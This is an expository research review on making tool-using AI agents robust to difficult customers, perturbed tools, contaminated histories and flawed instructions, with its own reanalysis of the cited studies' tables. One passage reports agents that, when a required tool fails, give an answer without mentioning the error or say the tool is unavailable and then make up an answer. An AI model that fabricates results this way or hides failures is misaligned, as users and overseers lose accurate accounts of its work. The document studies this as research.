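Customers can make flawed requests, but they can also type in fragments, doubt what the agent tells them or withhold their order number. Standard simulated users rarely behave like this. In real retail conversations, customers averaged 9.2 words per message, while the standard simulator powered by DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 54.6.

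*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes a program that writes varied personas for the simulated customer. For each task, it chooses a set of characters, decides which behaviours each shows, and writes instructions telling the simulator how to communicate, without changing what the customer wants. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the researchers keep versions whose conversations resemble those of real people and cover a wide range of human behaviour. In a blind comparison, people judged the resulting customers human 80.4% of the time, almost as often as real customers and well above the standard simulator's 46.5%.

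The team then used SFT to train two versions of Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, on successful τ²-Bench conversations. They trained one only on conversations with the standard simulator and the other on a mixture of standard and persona conversations. Both versions had the same amount of data, up to 48 training steps, and the same rule for choosing the final model. The first version is therefore a clean-tuned control, although "clean" here means that the user was cooperative.

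The team tested on new tasks, using four difficult customers from earlier work by He and colleagues. The table gives success rates in percent. In the combined rows, training and testing covered both domains.

| Domain | Training | Standard user | Sceptical | Incoherent | Impatient | Confused | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | None | 65.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 18.1 |
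| Retail | Standard users | 67.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 21.3 |
| Retail | With personas | 75.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Airline | None | 65.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| Airline | Standard users | 65.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| Airline | With personas | 65.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| Combined | None | 61.7 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
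| Combined | Standard users | 65.0 | 20.0 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 41.7 | 31.7 |
| Combined | With personas | 65.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 43.3 | 34.1 |

The paper reports an airline mean of 40.0 after standard training, but the four scores it lists average 33.8. If the individual scores are right, standard training made the airline agent slightly worse with difficult customers, and adding personas raised the mean by 7.5 points rather than the 1.3 implied by the reported means.

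These gains come from very few conversations. The scores are consistent with one attempt at each of 40 retail and 20 airline test tasks. If so, adding personas produced six more successes in 160 difficult retail conversations, six more in 80 airline ones, and about six more in 240 combined ones. In retail, five of the six extra successes came from confused customers and none from impatient ones. In the airline domain, four of the six came from impatient customers. These samples are too small to show which traits the agent learned to handle better.

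General improvement could also explain the retail result. Success with standard users rose 7.5 points, from 67.5% to 75.0%, while mean success with difficult users rose only 3.7 points. In the other two comparisons, success with standard users didn't change, so the gains with difficult users are better evidence of robustness.

### How new the four traits were

The paper treats the four difficult customers as outside the training distribution. Another team wrote their instructions, so the exact wording was probably new to the agent, but most of the customers' behaviour was not.

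The persona program started with four behaviours: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. One of the sample personas is a privacy advocate who is "extremely skeptical of data collection". An improved version also includes customers who become abrupt when the agent is slow, which resembles impatience. The researchers note that confused users' habit of second-guessing earlier turns was common in the persona conversations and rare in the standard ones. The largest retail gain was with confused customers, so it looks like ordinary learning from similar examples.

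It is harder to judge how new incoherent customers are. The improved program includes customers who send fragments, misspell words and answer only the last part of a question, but a customer can do all this and still make sense. Incoherent customers may therefore be the newest of the four kinds. Adding personas didn't help with them when training covered only retail or only the airline domain. When training covered both, it raised success from 38.3% to 45.0%, or four more successes in 60 conversations.

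Familiarity doesn't fully explain the pattern either. The starting list included a direct counterpart to the sceptical customers, yet success with them rose by only one conversation in retail and not at all elsewhere. An agent may need new skills to satisfy a sceptic, such as finding evidence for its claims, and a few varied conversations may not give it enough practice. So if an agent doesn't improve on a trait, that doesn't show the trait was new.

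To hold out one trait, such as scepticism, an experimenter would have to remove the customers who show it from the finished conversations and replace them with others so that the amount of training stayed equal. Deleting the trait from the starting list would not be enough. In a separate experiment, the researchers started the program with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers, and the editing process still recovered a similar range of human behaviour, including the friction that the list had left out.

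The team also tested both trained agents with real people. Thirty-six participants held 239 conversations without knowing which agent they had. The agent trained with personas completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of its conversations, compared with 18.6% of the other agent's. If the conversations are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference in success is about 6 points, so the 6.9-point gain could be due to chance.

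Real customers also differed less from the training personas than one might expect, because the researchers had optimised the personas to resemble real people in the same two domains. On-screen cards offered participants a cooperative reply and a resistant one, such as doubting the agent or withholding a detail. Participants wrote their own messages, but the cards encouraged some of the behaviour that the personas had been designed to imitate.

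## Tests that hold out whole kinds of error in tool use

Several studies of tool-using agents name the kinds of error, train on some and test on others, which most experiments on flawed instructions have not done. This design is better for testing transfer. However, nearly all the errors are in the tools, the tools' outputs or the agent's own earlier steps, while the user's instruction is usually sound. Applying the results to flawed guidance therefore requires an extra argument.

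### Learning from altered views of expert runs

In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) trained agents on recordings of experts using tools. At each point in a recording, the model proposes four possible next actions. A program discards any that it can't parse or that match the expert's action, then keeps the remaining action to which the model gives the highest probability. The expert's action becomes the preferred action, and the model's mistake the rejected one. The program never carries out either action, so this training needs no working environment.

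For a situation $s$, a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, training lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after an initial round of SFT, $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a small constant adjusted for the length of the actions. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the expert's action over its own mistake more strongly than the frozen copy does. The model also continues to imitate the expert through an SFT term.

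Chen and Yuille show the model each pair of actions in several altered views, and the right action stays the same in all of them. One view renames the tools, so that "find_user_id_by_name_zip" becomes "lookup_customer_by_name_zip" in both the tool list and the action. Another changes the format of the tool call. A further kind of view adds a mistake to the history: the agent calls the wrong tool, receives an error, remarks that the call failed and then takes the expert's action.

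They then tested the models on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, with two perturbations that resemble the altered views used in training and seven that do not. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, averaged over three training runs.

| Perturbation | Similar to training views? | SFT | SFT with altered views | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename tools | Yes | 54.1 | 62.5 | 90.4 |
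| Change the prompt's format | Yes | 52.3 | 60.9 | 88.7 |
| Rename arguments | No | 53.6 | 61.7 | 88.2 |
| Reorder arguments | No | 55.7 | 62.4 | 87.9 |
| Add filler text | No | 53.2 | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Move the relevant information | No | 51.8 | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| Add unrelated tools | No | 49.2 | 59.0 | 84.5 |
| Remove descriptions | No | 52.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Give tools unfamiliar aliases | No | 49.4 | 61.0 | 86.6 |

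Agentic-DPO averaged 89.6% on the two perturbations it was trained on and 86.9% on the seven held-out ones, a gap of 2.7 points. Plain SFT, which used no altered views, scored 53.2% and 52.3%, so the two groups seem about equally hard. Allowing for this 0.9-point difference leaves a gap of 1.8 points, which could be due to chance because scores varied by about 3 points between training runs.

A small gap doesn't prove transfer, because the gap would also be small if the altered views had helped with neither group and the preference training had raised every score. In Chen and Yuille's ablation, Agentic-DPO scored 88.0% on the original test and 76.6% on the perturbed one without any altered views, and 90.9% and 85.5% with them. The views therefore raised the perturbed score about 6 points more than the original score, which is a gain in robustness beyond the general improvement.

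They don't break the 76.6% down by perturbation. For the views to have had no effect on the held-out group, the model without them would have needed to score about 87% on the seven held-out perturbations and only about 41% on the two familiar ones. The two groups were equally hard for plain SFT, so that gap seems unlikely, and some transfer probably occurred.

The views also seem to have worked only in combination. The model scored 78.5% on the perturbed test with only new names and formats, and 75.3% with only mistakes in the history, both close to the 76.6% it scored without any views. Google's Gemma3-4B showed the same pattern, scoring 65.3% and 61.2% with each family of views alone, 64.0% with neither and 72.8% with both. Combining classes of rule mattered in the same way in Zhang and colleagues' rewriting task.

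The results for SFT with altered views are less reliable. The model's average in the table is about 61%, but the paper's main results give 81.1% for the same model and test. Its scores varied by more than 20 points between runs, which may be related to this discrepancy. If the higher figure is right, the contrast between preferred and rejected actions added about 4 points on perturbed tests, rather than 26.

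Some of the held-out perturbations are also less new than they seem from their labels. Renaming arguments and giving tools unfamiliar aliases are close to renaming tools. More importantly, at the severity tested, none of the nine introduces false information. The right action never changes, so a model can succeed by tolerating noise.

### Judging a step when the history contains an error

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of content. It used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite one earlier turn in each record of an agent's tool use so that the turn was plausible but wrong, and left all the other turns unchanged, including the last. It calls such a history contaminated.

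PAIR is a detector that reads the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and predicts whether the agent's latest step is correct. It does not predict whether the history is contaminated. It works in two stages:

$$s_1 = \sigma(w_1^\top h + b_1), \qquad s_2 = \sigma(w_2^\top [a; s_1] + b_2).$$

The first stage computes a score $s_1$ from the model's hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that represents the text at the end of the step. The second stage corrects that score using $a$, a set of statistics about attention (which parts of the earlier text the model draws on). Training sets the weights $w$ and $b$.

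The correction is necessary because hidden states can be misleading. Kim and colleagues built a test in which the wrong step agreed with an earlier error and the right step contradicted it. Detectors that used only hidden states performed at or below chance, often choosing the step that continued the error. A detector that used attention did much better than chance. The hidden state seems to reflect whether a step fits the earlier ones, so it is a poor guide to correctness when those steps contain an error.

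Kim and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen correct step a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They trained the detector's second stage on three types of contamination and tested it on the fourth, then compared it with a version trained on all four.

| Type held out | Example | Incorrect steps in the test | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
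|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | A fluent but faulty inference | 54 | 0.906 | 0.926 |
| Misread observation | Claiming that a call succeeded when it failed | 52 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Tool misuse | Calling the right tool with the wrong arguments | 22 | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| Stale memory | Using a value that later evidence has replaced | 10 | 0.874 | 0.892 |

The detector's AUROC fell only slightly when training left out some types of error. Leaving out one type lowered it by at most 0.025. Leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032, with the largest drop when the missing types were tool misuse and stale memory.

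The comparison lacks a version whose second stage trained only on clean histories, and nobody can calculate a transfer share without that baseline. If such a version scored 0.80 on reasoning errors, training on the other error types would have supplied most of the possible gain. A score of 0.90 would mean that this training added little and that most of the detector's ability was there without it.

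It's also unclear whether the held-out types were fully held out. According to the main text, the first stage trained on clean histories, but according to the appendix, it trained on a mixture of clean and contaminated ones. If the appendix is right, the first stage may have included the type of error left out of the second. GPT-4o-mini wrote all four types, so they may also share a style.

The smallest test sets are too small to reliably show small differences in AUROC. With ten incorrect steps, if just one rises past 18% of the correct steps in the ranking, AUROC falls by 0.018, which is the whole difference reported for stale memory.

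### Why detecting an error is not enough

A detector scores a step that already exists, whereas an agent has to produce one.

Kim and colleagues then used PAIR's scores to reward each step in RL. Compared with rewarding only the final outcome, this raised the agent's success rate from 18.5% to 24.9% on GTA, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, and from 38.8% to 45.0% on ToolBench. The GTA scores varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, though, and Kim and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. They held out no type of error in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the agents got better at recovering from new kinds of error.

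*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) gives a clearer example of the difference between predicting false answers and correcting them. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers could be used to predict when it would give a false answer. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off such neurons in three models, and the rate of false answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

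Their main aim was to find out whether these detectors work across subjects. They trained detectors on six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code) in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every detector on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain used for training and 0.563 in the others. Detectors transferred partly between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Detectors trained on code averaged 0.507 in other domains, barely better than guessing.

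In a few cases, a detector did worse than guessing. One trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements in one model, so it mostly ranked correct answers as more suspect than false ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons may play opposite roles in the two domains. Both tasks require a choice between fixed answers, so a simpler possibility is that the detector learned that one answer is usually wrong on code, while that answer is usually right on moral questions. Some test sets had as few as 26 questions, which could also produce extreme scores.

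This poor transfer doesn't contradict the results for PAIR, because the two studies changed different things, and a detector could work under one change and fail under the other. Kim and colleagues tested PAIR on new types of error but kept the tasks and tools the same. Vaddi and Vaddi tested the neuron detectors on new tasks, with different subjects, question formats and ranges of possible answers, and counted every wrong answer as the same type of error.

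Even so, the results give reason for caution about PAIR's narrow losses, since all its held-out errors came from familiar tasks. Kim and colleagues did apply reward models trained on GTA to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, and PAIR ranked first of 16 methods there. But that experiment didn't hold out a type of error, so a new task combined with a new type of error remains untested.

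### Four tiers of change in an agent's tools

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv and colleagues tested agents rather than detectors, using a simulated map service with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. An agent might have to find a place's name from its telephone number, then use the name to find its location. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 such tasks with sound requests and working tools, once with SFT and once with RL. They then tested both versions on tasks with changes they had kept out of training.

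Lv and colleagues arranged the changes in four tiers. Perception covers how the agent reads requests and tool descriptions, and interaction covers how it responds to what the tools return. Reasoning covers changes to the rules or to the order in which tools depend on each other. Internalisation covers tasks that the agent should refuse and a move to a new domain. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of training. Where they changed several tools separately, it gives the average.

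| Tier | What changes | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | The request is indirect or vague | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Perception | Irrelevant detail surrounds the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | Random codes replace tool names | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Perception | A familiar tool's description now forbids its old use | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | A tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
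| Interaction | A tool returns an error | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Interaction | A tool names its replacement | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Reasoning | A price calculation uses a new rule | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reasoning | Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalisation | The task concerns medical registration | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The RL agent did better than the SFT agent on every change to the tools. The difference was largest when a tool returned a message saying that it was obsolete and naming its replacement. The RL agent usually switched, while the SFT agent often carried on as if the original call had succeeded. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the training data: every example the SFT agent imitated had gone smoothly, so it could learn to produce the next action without reading what the tool returned.

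The RL agent also saw errors from its own failed calls during training, because a failed call returned a basic error code. The SFT agent had no such practice, so part of the RL agent's advantage may come from having seen errors rather than from anything else about RL.

The RL agent handled unfamiliar tools better than the SFT agent, but it was less robust to changes in the user's request, which are the closest thing in this study to flawed instructions. When irrelevant detail surrounded the request, the RL agent's score fell from 91.4% to 61.0%, while the SFT agent's fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%. When the request was indirect or vague, the RL agent's score fell by about 17 points and the SFT agent's by 4.

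Reversing the order of the tools hurt both agents badly. In training, the agent found a telephone number by first finding the location. In this test, it needed the telephone number to find the location. The tool descriptions explained this, but both agents often kept to the old order. The SFT agent's earlier checkpoints are also evidence on whether clean training makes a model more fragile. The untrained model succeeded on 20.2% of the reversed-order tasks. After 400 steps of SFT, that fell to 13.4%, even though accuracy on ordinary tasks had risen from 29.3% to about 81%. By 800 steps, success on the reversed-order tasks had recovered to 39.7%.

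### When a tool fails and nothing can replace it

The last tier includes tasks in which a necessary tool fails and no other tool can replace it. The agent should then say that it can't complete the task. The model did so 12.2% of the time before training and 0.2% of the time after 800 steps of SFT. Lv and colleagues report that the RL agent also seldom refused.

The SFT agent typically gave an answer without mentioning the error, while the RL agent often said that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer anyway. The RL agent had detected the problem but had not learned how to respond to it. Its reward covered only correct answers and formatting, so refusing had never earned it a reward, just as refusing earns none in RL on solvable maths problems.

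### Training on one kind of disturbance at a time

Lv and colleagues then replaced 30% of the clean examples in the SFT data with examples containing one of three kinds of disturbance. In the first kind, a tool returned unexpected feedback, such as a notice that a value was out of date, and the example showed how to recover. In the second, the agent refused after a fatal error. In the third, the names and descriptions of the tools were reworded.

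They also trained a separate model on each kind alone, which is close to the single-kind design that a test of transfer needs. The model trained on clean examples for the same 800 steps serves as a control. The first three columns show the change in accuracy from the undisturbed test, so values closer to zero are better. The last column shows how often the agent refused after a fatal error.

| Disturbance in training | Forbidden familiar tool | Redirected tool | Reversed order | Refusal |
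|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Some of these figures don't match the detailed results in the paper's appendix, so comparisons within this table are safer than comparisons with the earlier table. Lv and colleagues emphasise that each kind of training mainly helped with its own weakness, but there was some transfer. Training on unexpected feedback reduced the loss from forbidden tools by 20.3 points, compared with 46.3 for training on all three kinds together, which gives a transfer share of roughly 0.4. Training on reworded tools reduced the loss from redirected tools by 11.1 points out of a possible 40.0, a share of about 0.3.

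Reversed order is the best test of a new kind, because none of the three disturbances reversed anything. Training on reworded tools alone still reduced the loss from 28.0 to 10.6. This is probably because a model that sees the same tool under many names has to read its description, where it can also learn that the order has changed.

By contrast, training on unexpected feedback or reworded tools raised refusal by less than 2 points, whereas training on refusal directly raised it to over 99%. An agent can therefore learn to recover from one error without learning to stop when recovery is impossible. Learning to refuse also did not make the agent give up on everything. The model trained on all three kinds lost only 5.3 points when a tool redirected it, so it could distinguish failures that had an alternative from failures that did not.

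### What a tool error and a flawed instruction would have to share

Suppose the cooking agent reads in a supply list that the flour is on the top shelf, but the shelf is empty. Now suppose it reads the same false claim in the recipe instead. The agent has the same evidence in both cases and should look elsewhere. If it learned from the first case to compare what it reads with what it finds, it should handle the second easily.

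It may instead have learned that lists of supplies can be wrong. Developers train language models to follow instructions and to treat tool outputs as information, so an agent could reasonably give a recipe more authority than a list. Training on faulty tool outputs would then not change how much it relies on recipes. The findings on hidden states suggest a further difficulty, because a model that favours steps that fit the earlier text will also favour following a faulty guide in that text.

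In most of the tests by Lv and colleagues, the text in front of the agent was correct and the agent's habits were out of date, so it succeeded by believing a new description or obeying a message to use another tool. An agent with flawed guidance has to doubt the text instead. Training on redirected tools could even make an agent easier to mislead, because it rewards quickly obeying the latest message. NoisyAgent's misleading tool results are closer to the case of flawed guidance, since the agent has to doubt what it reads.

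A tool failure also tends to be obvious, while a recipe can list the wrong ingredient without any sign of the error. The RL agent succeeded 89.1% of the time when a tool's output named its replacement, but 62.5% when a tool returned nothing and gave no error message. If training on tool errors helps with flawed instructions, it is therefore likely to help most with flaws that produce an obvious conflict, such as directions to a road that is closed.

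Lv and colleagues could directly test transfer between kinds of error with the model and requests they already have. Their last tier includes requests with a necessary condition removed, which the agent should refuse, as it should after a fatal tool error. They trained a model on fatal errors but report its refusals only for those errors. Running that model on both incomplete and complete requests would show whether an agent that has learned to stop when a tool fails also stops when the user has left out a necessary condition.
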